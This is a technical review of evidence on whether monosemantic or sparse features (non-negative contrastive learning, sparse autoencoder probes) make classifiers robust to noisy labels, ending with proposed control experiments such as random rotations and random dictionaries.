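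The theorems also don't closely match the experiments they are meant to explain. With two classes and 25% noise, the right label is three times as common as the wrong one. In the 40-class simulation, it is 4.3 times as common as each wrong label, and on ImageNet-100 with 90% noise, it is 11 times as common. Two-class problems with those ratios would have noise rates of about 19% and 8%, where even the unadjusted J favours the polysemantic feature.

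### What noise costs when data are limited

The theorems don't explain the simulation's reversal. The most likely cause is that wrong labels make it harder to estimate a classifier from a limited number of examples. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, separate this difficulty from any change in the best classifier itself. They prove that symmetric noise leaves the best classifier unchanged as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For 40 classes the limit is 97.5%. With unlimited data, 90% noise should therefore do little harm to either set of features in the simulation, and the polysemantic ones should keep roughly their 8-point lead.

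With limited data, they show that a classifier chosen to make the fewest errors on the noisy labels has an expected excess error of at most about

(1/κ) √(V/n)

n is the number of training examples, V measures how flexible the classifier is, and κ is how much of the right label's lead over the other labels remains after the noise. The full bound has a further term, which is zero for symmetric noise below the limit. When each example clearly belongs to one class, κ = 1 − ηK/(K − 1) for K classes and a noise rate η. At 90% noise, κ is 0.091 for 100 classes and 0.077 for 40, so the bound is 11 and 13 times as large, respectively, as with correct labels. Since n is under a square root, offsetting the noise would take 121 or 169 times as many examples.

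A feature set can therefore help in two ways. It can reduce V by giving the classifier fewer directions in which to fit mistakes, or it can separate the classes widely enough that errors in the estimated weights seldom change a prediction. The first can't explain the simulation, because both versions of h have 20 usable dimensions. The second might, because interference between shared concepts leaves smaller margins between classes, so a classifier with imprecise weights misclassifies more of the examples near the boundaries. The monosemantic classifier can also get only 20 classes right, which makes its task simpler. Repeating the simulation with ten and then a hundred times as many training examples would test this account. If it is correct, the polysemantic features should once again perform better.

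The theory most relevant to real networks predates the robustness papers. In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) study a linear classifier trained on ordinary contrastive features. They assume that each class consists of compact subclasses, such as apples and oranges within fruit, and that the random variations used in contrastive training rarely make images from different subclasses look alike. Under these assumptions, they prove that the features vary strongly along only a few directions, one per subclass, and that these directions line up well with the correct labels. The classifier learns quickly along the strong directions and can memorise few wrong labels along the weak ones.

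In their bound on the error, the main contribution of the noise is

σ² (K̄/n) / (1 + β)²

where σ² is the size of the noise, K̄ the number of subclasses and β the strength of the weight penalty. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. If it had one subclass per class, K̄/n would be 0.002. If the features varied equally along all 2,048 dimensions, the corresponding figure would be 0.041, about twenty times as large. The bound also has a term for noise that enters through the weak directions, which shrinks as the penalty increases. Zhang and colleagues report no penalty for their classifiers, so in their experiments this second source of error may have been large.

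This theory doesn't require a strong direction to coincide with a single dimension, and rotating the features would leave the bound unchanged. The theory could still explain why non-negative features did better on ImageNet-100 if non-negative training produces fewer strong directions or aligns them more closely with the classes. One could check whether it does by measuring how much the features vary along each direction, for both kinds of training and for both the encoder and projector outputs, using only the frozen features and a standard matrix decomposition.

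Xue and colleagues also found that contrastive pretraining slows overfitting at first during fine-tuning, but the network eventually fits the wrong labels unless the training method prevents it. That would be consistent with the poor results at high noise rates after 100 epochs of fine-tuning, with or without non-negative features.

Zhu and colleagues tested their theory on images that people had mislabelled. They trained a plain linear classifier on features from DINOv2, ignored the noise, and chose the classifier's settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with human errors, it scored 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best of four specialised methods. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10, where 40% of the labels are wrong, it scored 95.7%, slightly below the best specialised method's 96.3%. DINOv2 is a much larger model, so the comparison is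 weak evidence about the methods themselves.

They report that accuracy stayed nearly flat as noise increased, even with features from ordinary contrastive training on CIFAR-10. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, accuracy with ordinary encoder features fell from 68.6% to 33.0% at 60% noise. The datasets and networks differ, but well-chosen classifier settings are an obvious possible explanation for part of the gap.

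### Do correct predictions rely on purer dimensions?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in a trained classifier, using one fitted to labels that were 90% wrong. For each test image, they found the dimension with the largest activation and looked up its semantic consistency. These are the averages, in per cent:

| Dataset | Wrongly classified images | Correctly classified images |
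|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.4 | 14.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | 16.3 | 22.5 |

They conclude that classifiers that perform well under noise tend to depend on monosemantic features. The comparison can't support that, because it selects the dimension with the largest activation for each image, which pretraining fixes before the classifier sees any label. The classifier may give that dimension almost no weight. To measure what a prediction depends on, one would multiply each activation by the classifier's weight for the predicted class and take the dimension with the largest product. Their example of boathouses and jeans does use the classifier's weights, but it covers only two classes.

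The gap of about six points probably reflects how easy the images are. An image that strongly activates a dimension with high consistency is likely to belong to that dimension's most common class, so almost any reasonable classifier would tend to get it right, whether its training labels were clean or noisy. Differences between classes could also produce the gap, since boathouses look alike while jeans appear in varied pictures. Repeating the comparison with a classifier trained on correct labels would show whether the gap depends on noise. If it is just as wide there, it can't explain robustness. Comparing right and wrong predictions within each class would also control for some classes being easier than others.

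All four scores are far above the 1.0 of ordinary contrastive features and are most consistent with non-negative features. Averaging the two columns, weighted by the non-negative classifier's accuracy, gives about 12% for CIFAR-100 and 19% for ImageNet-100. These are roughly one and a half times the averages for all non-negative dimensions (8.2% and 12.3%), which is plausible if an image's strongest dimension is somewhat purer than a typical one. If the scores do come from non-negative features, the analysis compares easy and hard images within a single monosemantic network and includes no polysemantic features.

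### Noisy and adversarial inputs

Sharing dimensions does clearer harm when the inputs are noisy instead of the labels. If each concept carries independent random noise of variance λ², the noise in x₁ has variance λ², but the noise in x₁ − x₂ has variance 2λ² because it combines two sources. Zhang and colleagues prove a result like the one for labels, in which J falls by a larger proportion for the polysemantic feature and drops below that of x₁ once λ reaches 0.55. (Their discussion of the theorem gives 0.25, which is wrong, because J at that level is still about 3.8 for x₁ − x₂ and 3.2 for x₁.) The same objection applies, since x₁ − x₂ still scores higher on the scale-free ratio at any noise level.

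Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attributes them to interference between concepts that share dimensions, and argues that this would explain why networks trained to resist such attacks also become easier to interpret. It also argues that these networks lose accuracy on ordinary inputs because reducing superposition reduces their capacity. This trade-off is close to the one Zhang and colleagues set out to challenge, but the paper concerns altered inputs, which may not affect a classifier in the same way as wrong training labels.

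## Independent tests of sparse features

Most outside tests of sparse features use language models, and most add a sparse autoencoder to a trained model instead of changing how the model is trained. Researchers then check whether a simple classifier learns better from the autoencoder's latents than from the model's ordinary activations. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on images, but their strongest results came from features that were sparse from the start.

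### 113 text-classification tasks

The largest such test is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. In an earlier post about a two-week trial, Kantamneni and Engels explained that an ordinary linear probe should always fit its training data at least as well as a probe on latents, but they hoped sparse features would help when data were scarce or labels were corrupted.

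For each task, they ran the text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and took the activations of one middle layer at the last token (a word or part of a word). They passed these through existing autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. To make each SAE probe, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier fitted to the ordinary activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, each tuned over ten settings. The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

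The "quiver of arrows" rule for comparing methods selects the method with the best AUC on each dataset's validation examples and counts only that method's AUC on the test examples. The rule is applied once with the five baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two results is how much SAE probes improve test AUC when the method has to be chosen without seeing the test answers.

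Without such a rule, adding methods can seem to improve results even when the new methods are no better. Suppose five baselines and six SAE probes all have a true AUC of 0.80. With 100 test examples, the fewest in any of the datasets, chance moves each score by about 0.045. The best of all eleven test scores would be about 0.02 higher on average than the best of the five baseline scores. This estimate treats the scores as independent, but they share test examples, so the real bias would be smaller. Kantamneni and Engels nearly made this mistake. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that SAE probes first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but that when they chose methods by validation score, they could not reliably pick the better one.

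With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the rule selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average improvement at any number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, or at any share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%.

With only two or three training examples, none could be spared for validation, so the researchers used the training score instead. Even with a few more examples, most methods had perfect validation scores. The researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe with the smallest autoencoder and the most latents, so at these sizes they were mostly testing one SAE probe against the baselines. That probe still did not raise the average, which is evidence against a large benefit from sparse features when data are scarce.

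### Flipped labels

For label noise, Kantamneni and colleagues abandoned the rule, because the validation labels were corrupted too. With balanced classes and a share η of labels flipped at random, a probe whose true AUC is A has an expected AUC on the noisy labels of

0.5 + (1 − 2η)(A − 0.5)

The better probe still has the higher expected score, but the gap shrinks. At 40% noise, probes with true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85 would score 0.56 and 0.57. The validation set was a fifth of the data, or about 205 examples. At that size, chance moves each noisy score by about 0.04, so the choice between the two probes would be close to random.

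They instead compared two fixed methods, logistic regression on ordinary activations and an SAE probe with 128 latents from the smallest autoencoder, at eleven noise rates from 0 to 50%. On average, the SAE probe was no better at any noise rate. It did better on many individual datasets, but the share of datasets where it did so depended little on the noise rate. In the image experiments, the advantage of sparse features grew with noise, so the two sets of results differ in more than the size of the effect. They repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different autoencoder, and again found no improvement.

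The SAE probe's settings were chosen using correct labels, which is a weakness of the test. With correct labels, probes did better when the autoencoder had more active latents and when the probe kept more latents. Zhang and colleagues found the same for images with correct labels, but the best number of active latents fell as label noise increased. A sparser probe might therefore have done better at 40% noise.

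Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, which contains real labelling mistakes. The majority vote of three large language models differed from 25% of the labels, though this may overstate the errors, since people disagreed with 13% in an earlier check. The researchers trained the probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. A single latent that responds to ungrammatical text was about as accurate overall as logistic regression. It was considerably better on the sentences with disputed labels, so it must have been worse on the others. A classifier that fits its training labels less closely will tend to show this pattern whether or not its features are monosemantic.

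### A clean feature that failed

SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". One latent detected it almost perfectly in English, with an AUC above 0.99, and an automatic description of the latent mentions only living rooms and parlours. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent is monosemantic by most definitions, but its concept was narrower than the one the task needed.

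A reader of the *Takeaways* post objected that even a perfect autoencoder might do badly in these tests. All the probes used the same layer, where the model may not represent a given concept, and a complicated concept may need more than 128 latents. Ordinary probes can still work by combining many weakly related activations. This is a fair reason not to judge autoencoders in general by these results, but it matters less for robustness, since a practitioner with noisy labels would face the same limits.

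Comparisons between kinds of autoencoder are less informative. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs, and the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the standard tests, found that the kind of probing they used was the most reliable measure it examined, but that even this measure was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

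### Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's classifiers

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar conclusion from a single task. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to detect requests with harmful intent. They used 4,046 examples for training and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the data from other sources. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the familiar data but did distinctly worse on the data from other sources, and a probe on a single latent could not fit even the training set.

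Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded information. When the team fitted an ordinary probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on shifted data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the second drop to 0.039. The team shifted away from basic autoencoder research partly because of these results.

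The experiment provides little evidence about wrong labels or scarce data. Smith and colleagues distinguish between noise, which is specific to the training examples, and spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original data but not elsewhere. With thousands of examples, neither kind of probe learned the noise, so the comparison tested how they handled spurious correlations. It was also slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because the team had used the latents to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as questions appearing only in the harmless set, and removed them before training either probe.

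Anthropic's earlier results were more favourable. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They compared classifiers that used the latents of a sparse autoencoder (the "dictionary learning features" of the title) with classifiers that used ordinary activations. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, the classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for ordinary activations. On prompts written by people, ordinary activations did slightly better. Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

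The main difference between these results is how the researchers combined the tokens of a prompt. Bricken and colleagues took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Bricken's team did the same with the ordinary activations, which makes a weak baseline. For example, suppose a concept is present in a token when the first of two activations exceeds the second. One prompt has tokens (3, 3) and (0, 0), so the concept is absent. Another has (3, 0) and (0, 3), so it is present in the first token. The highest values are (3, 3) for both prompts, so no classifier given only those values could tell them apart. A latent dedicated to the concept would separate them, because it would be zero throughout the first prompt and positive in the second.

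Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on 60 of their datasets, using a stronger baseline, an attention probe, which learns which tokens of ordinary activations to weight most:

| SAE probe | Baseline on ordinary activations | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value in the prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention probe, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

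The SAE probe's win rate rose about ninefold when only it could see the whole prompt, but giving the baseline the same access removed more than half of that increase. Smith and colleagues found little benefit from combining tokens, perhaps because their model already gathers information about harmfulness at the end of the user's message.

The autoencoder's training data probably mattered too. For the 0.96 result, Bricken and colleagues used an autoencoder trained on a mixture that was 90% biology text. They also found that latents did not protect against a spurious correlation. In their synthetic data, instructions about academic formatting mostly accompanied harmless prompts. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, both classifiers labeled almost all of them harmless.

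### A favourable test with wrong labels

The best evidence for the robustness claim in language models comes from Goodfire, a developer of interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to a shopping company's AI agent. The filter used probes to classify each token from Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The engineers trained the probes on synthetic messages to protect customers' privacy, then tested them on real messages in English and Japanese. SAE probes found more of the personal information in the real messages than probes on ordinary activations, including attention probes. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure of recall and beat them on the other.

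Goodfire also corrupted between 1% and 50% of the training labels. SAE probes generally did better than ordinary ones across these noise rates, even in English, where they had no advantage with correct labels. This is what we would expect if Zhang and colleagues' claim is right. However, Goodfire presents the result only in charts, and the noise was mild, with one type of personal information mislabeled as another. None of the wrong labels marked personal information as harmless, which is the mistake that would matter most to a filter.

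The choice of classifier may explain much of the difference from Kantamneni and colleagues' results. In almost all the noise experiments, Goodfire used random forests, which combine many decision trees. A tree splits the data on one dimension at a time, so it benefits when a single dimension matches a concept, whereas a linear classifier with an ordinary squared penalty doesn't. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues found that single decision trees did better on latents than on ordinary activations, although logistic regression beat both.

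Monosemantic dimensions could therefore have an advantage for classifiers that treat dimensions separately. But Goodfire could have used a stronger baseline in its noise tests. Its engineers had found that boosted trees worked better than random forests on ordinary activations with correct labels, yet they used boosted trees in only one of the noise comparisons. They also suggest other reasons for their favourable results, including a larger gap between training and test data, a narrower autoencoder and the Japanese text.

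### Image networks

Cui and colleagues provide the closest thing to an outside rerun of non-negative contrastive learning. They trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary and non-negative contrastive learning as baselines for their own method, BayesNCL, and averaged the linear-probe results over three random seeds. With correct labels, the non-negative version scored 0.1 points lower than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10, 1.0 higher on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 higher on ImageNet-100. The average gain was 0.7 points, close to the 0.6 that Wang and colleagues reported. The non-negative features had semantic-consistency scores of 9.9% on CIFAR-100 and 14.9% on ImageNet-100, similar to Zhang and colleagues' scores.

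So the small gain on clean data is reproducible with this baseline, though not with the stronger one that Kuang and colleagues used.

BayesNCL adds a small network that switches off some dimensions for each image, with the aim of removing common background features such as blue sky. Cui and colleagues tried several versions, and their ImageNet-100 results allow a rough check on whether cleaner dimensions go with better accuracy:

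| Training method | Semantic consistency | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 1.0 | 68.3 |
| Non-negative (NCL) | 14.9 | 69.6 |
| NCL, keeping only the largest features | 14.3 | 70.1 |
| BayesNCL | 36.1 | 70.4 |
| BayesNCL, partial switching | 33.2 | 69.9 |
| BayesNCL, one-layer switch | 40.9 | 69.6 |
| BayesNCL, three-layer switch | 26.4 | 68.1 |
| BayesNCL, switch penalty also trains the encoder | 22.3 | 67.5 |

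Among the seven non-negative versions, the correlation between consistency and accuracy is 0.18. The version with the highest consistency was no more accurate than plain NCL, and two versions with higher consistency than NCL did worse than ordinary contrastive learning. A method can more than double the consistency score without gaining a full point of accuracy. Seven versions are too few to rule out a relationship, and these probes used correct labels.

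Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, tested the same general idea with a different method. They turned the MonoSemanticity score of Pach and colleagues into a training loss. Comparing every pair of images is slow, but they showed that the score equals

( ‖Σ aₙhₙ‖² − Σ aₙ² ) / ( (Σ aₙ)² − Σ aₙ² )

where aₙ is the dimension's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and hₙ is a second network's description of that image, scaled to length 1. For two images that both fully activate the dimension and have similarity s, this gives (2 + 2s − 2)/(4 − 2) = s, as it should. The sums need only one pass through the images. For 50,000 images, this cut the computing time from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds, so anyone checking monosemanticity in a rerun can now do it on a full validation set.

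Adding the loss while fine-tuning a ResNet-50 and a CLIP model raised accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.6%, similar to the gains from non-negative training on clean data. The loss relies on similarities from a second, frozen network, so some of the improvement may come from what that network has learned rather than from cleaner dimensions.

### The record of reruns

As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a rerun of the noisy-label or few-label image experiments, of MonoLoRA or of DecPO. Nor do other papers seem to use MonoLoRA or DecPO as a baseline. The outside evidence is as follows:

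| Original result | Outside rerun | Related idea tested on other models |
|---|---|---|
| NCL, correct labels | Cui and colleagues: similar gain. Kuang and colleagues: no gain over a stronger baseline | Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues: small gain |
| NCL and autoencoders, wrong labels | None found | Kantamneni and colleagues: no gain. Goodfire: gain |
| NCE, few or wrong labels | None found | Kantamneni and colleagues: no gain from latents |
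| MonoLoRA | None found | SAILS and LoRI: gains, but from different methods |
| DecPO | None found | FPO: little or no gain over a similar constraint without sparse features |

FPO is not a fully independent test because it shares two authors with DecPO. Other papers build on the original work without testing its robustness claims. For example, *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) adds a non-negative contrastive loss to a sparse autoencoder, citing Wang and colleagues' uniqueness theorem in support, and reports fewer dead dimensions than an ordinary autoencoder.

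Few groups repeat published experiments exactly, so the lack of reruns doesn't count against the findings. Some of the work is easy to repeat because Wang and colleagues released training logs and pretrained networks for both kinds of contrastive learning on all three image datasets. Their ImageNet-100 projector has 2,048 outputs, the same number as the one in the noisy-label experiment. If the files include the projector, someone could rerun that experiment without the long pretraining. The CIFAR-100 networks are less suitable because their projectors have an eighth as many outputs. MonoLoRA would take more work to repeat because the instructions that Zhang and colleagues published with their code cover only the image experiments.

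### Why the text and image results may differ

The difference in results between binary tasks with at most half the labels flipped and 100 classes with 90% noise is unlikely to be due to the noise level alone. There are two reasonable ways to match the noise levels. Matching the ratio of right labels to any one kind of wrong label gives an equivalent binary noise rate of about 8%. Matching κ, the part of the right label's lead that survives the noise, gives about 45%, since 1 − 2 × 0.45 is close to the 0.09 for 100 classes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested rates near both and found no average gain at either.

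Most language-model studies added an autoencoder after training. Such an autoencoder loses information, as Smith and colleagues showed, whereas non-negative training lets the whole network adapt. But this isn't enough to explain why the results differ, because Zhang and colleagues also tested an autoencoder added after training. At 90% label noise on ImageNet-100, it gained 11.2 points, most of what non-negative training gained.

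Tuning is a more plausible explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths for logistic regression, spanning ten orders of magnitude, whereas Zhang and colleagues report no penalty for their image classifiers. A tuned penalty already reduces overfitting, so sparse features have less of it to prevent. This would also fit the smaller gains in other comparisons with stronger baselines.

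The SAE probes were also at a disadvantage to the image classifiers, because Kantamneni and colleagues used the training labels to choose 128 of about 16,000 latents, while Zhang and colleagues gave their classifier all 2,048. Flipping 40% of the labels shrinks the expected difference between the class averages to a fifth, but leaves the chance variation about as large. More of the chosen latents will then be irrelevant, and a later penalty can't restore the useful ones that were left out. Having very few examples also leads to more irrelevant latents being chosen.

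Finally, the image networks learned their features from the same photographs that the classifiers later labeled, while Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders trained on general text for tasks as varied as basketball players and cancer reports. Training on data closer to the task helped in both of the other language-model studies that tried it. Bricken and colleagues got better results on most of their test sets after adding more biology text, and Smith and colleagues closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe by training further on chat data.

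## Controls that isolate monosemanticity

No robustness experiment so far has changed monosemanticity alone. The procedure below separates it from the other effects of non-negative training. The first test takes the least compute because it needs no new pretraining.

### Rotate the features

One control is to multiply the frozen features by a random rotation matrix R after any ReLU, immediately before the classifier. Each new dimension mixes all the old ones, so single dimensions no longer stand for single concepts, but every distance and angle between images stays the same. R can be made by filling a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then using a QR decomposition to make its columns perpendicular and of length 1.

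Now train the classifier again. If it starts from zero weights and learns by plain gradient descent, its predictions will not change. One training step on the original features f is

w_c ← w_c − a [ Σ (p_c − y_c) f + λw_c ]

where w_c holds the weights for class c, a is the learning rate, p_c is the probability the classifier gives to class c, and y_c is 1 if the image carries the label c and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the images in the batch. The last term comes from a squared-weight penalty, and setting λ to 0 removes it.

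Let v_c be the weights of a second classifier, which sees the rotated features Rf in the same order. At every step, v_c = Rw_c:

1. Both classifiers start at zero, and rotating zero gives zero.
2. If v_c = Rw_c before a step, the second classifier's score for an image is (Rw_c)·(Rf). Rotation preserves dot products, so this equals w_c·f, and both classifiers give the same probabilities.
3. The second classifier's bracket is then Σ (p_c − y_c) Rf + λRw_c, which is R times the first classifier's bracket. Both terms in the update have rotated together, so v_c = Rw_c after the step too.

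The two classifiers therefore agree on every image after every step, apart from rounding errors. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proved this for fully trained logistic regression with a squared penalty, and listed the unpenalised version as another case. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that it also holds for gradient descent with very small steps, no matter when training stops. According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026), adding momentum does not change this.

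If the classifier trained in this way, a gain in the frozen-feature experiments would therefore have to come from the geometry of the features (how they arrange the images relative to one another). Zhang and colleagues don't name their classifier's optimiser or starting weights, so the first thing to check is whether their released settings files match these conditions.

The rotation may not lower monosemanticity, so this is also worth checking. *Network Dissection* (2017) rotated a layer of the image network AlexNet and found that its individual units matched fewer distinct concepts, although the layer could still separate classes equally well. But *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found no such drop in layers without an activation function. Semantic consistency is a poor measure here, because dense features always get the lowest possible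 score. A better measure is the share of the most common class among, say, the 50 images that activate each dimension most strongly.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a deer has the features (1, 0) and an aeroplane has (0, 0.2), and a positive score means "deer". The classifier starts with zero weights, so it gives each answer a probability of one half. At a learning rate of 1, its first step adds half the deer's features to the weights and subtracts half the aeroplane's. The table shows this step before and after a 45-degree rotation, then the same comparison with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

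| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Aeroplane | (0, 0.2) | (−0.14, 0.14) |
| New image | (0.3, 0.5) | (−0.14, 0.57) |
| Weights, gradient descent | (0.5, −0.1) | (0.42, 0.28) |
| New image's score | 0.10 (deer) | 0.10 (deer) |
| Weights, Adam | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| New image's score | −0.20 (aeroplane) | 0.42 (deer) |

A model trained with gradient descent gives the new image the same score with or without the rotation. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient. Those signs depend on the axes, so in this example the rotation reverses the Adam-trained model's answer.

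### The exceptions

Several common choices make a classifier sensitive to the axes:

- **L1 penalties**, which add up the absolute values of the weights. In the example, rotation raises this sum from 0.60 to 0.71, while the sum of squares stays at 0.26.
- **Adam** and similar optimisers. Singh's list also includes RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor.
- **Per-dimension normalisation**, such as giving every feature the same variance. This stretches each axis separately, and rotated features have different variances.
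- **Decision trees** that split on one dimension at a time, which may have helped sparse features in Goodfire's noise tests.

Random starting weights are a partial exception. Two individual runs will differ, but Ng notes that their predictions have the same distribution if the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Starting from zero removes this difference between runs, as does multiplying the starting weights by R.

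The argument also doesn't cover language-model fine-tuning with Adam. The units inside a LoRA adapter can be rotated without changing the model, but Singh found that under Adam, two copies that differ only by such a rotation diverge at the first step.

### Test alignment where it could matter

These exceptions are the settings in which one concept per dimension could help directly. If a class depends on only a few dimensions, a classifier biased toward few non-zero weights can ignore the rest. A rotation-invariant classifier can't have this bias because, as *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains, it does equally well on every rotated version of a problem, including versions in which the class depends on all the dimensions.

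In one of Ng's experiments, only one feature mattered and the training set had 100 examples. As the number of irrelevant features grew towards 1,000, logistic regression kept a very low error rate with an L1 penalty, but its error rate approached 50% with a squared penalty.

Ghosh and colleagues studied labels drawn at random from the correct probabilities, which makes some of them wrong. For n examples with d features, of which s matter, they proved that a rotation-invariant method has an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n, while a simple method that favours sparse weights achieves order (s log d)/n. With 2,048 features of which 20 matter, the first is about 13 times the second. This is only a rough guide, because the orders leave out constant factors and the proof assumes two classes and normally distributed features.

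Rotating the features tests whether aligning dimensions with single concepts improves robustness. The test fits an L1-penalised classifier to non-negative and ordinary features, each with and without rotation, and retunes the penalty after each rotation. The results support this explanation if rotation lowers accuracy for the non-negative features but hardly affects the ordinary ones, and if the drop grows with label noise. If rotation makes no difference, the benefit does not come from single-concept dimensions. Alignment has practical value only if the unrotated L1 classifier also beats the best classifier with a squared penalty.

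L1 is a better choice than Adam for this test because rotation can harm Adam for reasons unrelated to concepts. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained small networks on two-dimensional synthetic data. Adam learned a better boundary than gradient descent, but after a rotation of less than six degrees it learned a worse one.

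A useful check is to reorder the dimensions and flip some of their signs. Neither L1 nor Adam is sensitive to this, so a change in accuracy larger than the usual variation between runs suggests a mistake in the code.

### Replace the learned dictionary with a random one

An autoencoder's dictionary is the set of directions it uses to encode and rebuild features. A random dictionary can produce equally sparse codes without having learned any concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions that kept one part random. The figures below are for the language model Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 of 73,728 latents active:

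| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the probes. Measured from that baseline, the fixed random decoder achieved about 87% of the trained autoencoder's gain with one latent and 85% with five. In Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests, which covered three layers in two models, the trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons with one latent and in 20 of 30 for editing, although they write that the random baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Learning the dictionary therefore helps, but a high probe score is weak evidence that the dictionary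 has learned the right concepts.

They didn't test wrong labels. A test on ImageNet-100 could multiply the ordinary features by a random 2,048-by-2,048 matrix and keep the 256 largest entries for each image, as many as Zhang and colleagues kept. This random code needs no training, because the classifier never uses the decoder. At 90% label noise, ordinary features scored 34.5% and the trained autoencoder's code scored 45.7%. If the random code scores around 45%, sparsity explains the gain. If it stays near 35%, the learned dictionary matters, which would be evidence for monosemanticity. A score of 43% would mean that sparsity accounts for about three quarters of the gain.

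The comparison is informative only if the random code is also less monosemantic than the trained one. Latents active on a random eighth of the validation images would have a semantic consistency of about 2% by chance, compared with 7.2% for the trained autoencoder. A random code of real features will probably score between the two, since similar images tend to activate the same random directions.

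Measures of monosemanticity need a random baseline too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. They used a judge model to test how well short descriptions of the latents predicted when those latents were active. In the larger models, the scores were often close to those for trained models. However, latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. In an image experiment, the equivalent baseline would be the score of an untrained ResNet-18 with the same share of active dimensions.

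### Match everything else

Each set of features in the comparison is one arm of the experiment. The arms should also be equal in these respects:

| Make equal | How | Likely cause if the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Use the projector output in every arm, then repeat with the encoder output | The choice of layer, as in the projector comparison |
| Scale | Divide each arm's features by a single number so that their average lengths match | Larger features, which a classifier fits faster |
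| Working dimensions | Remove dead dimensions from the non-negative features, and reduce the ordinary ones to the same number by principal components | Fewer weights with which to memorise mistakes |
| Active dimensions | Turn the ordinary features into a random code with as many active entries as the non-negative features have | Sparsity |
| Regularisation | Tune the penalty and stopping time separately for each arm and noise rate | A poorly tuned baseline |

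A gain that remains under all of these controls is much better evidence for monosemantic training than the published gains. The second row specifies a single scaling factor because scaling each dimension separately would invalidate the rotation argument. For the third row, if 17% of the 2,048 dimensions were dead, as in the case Wang and colleagues mention, the classifier would have about 170,000 working weights instead of 204,800.

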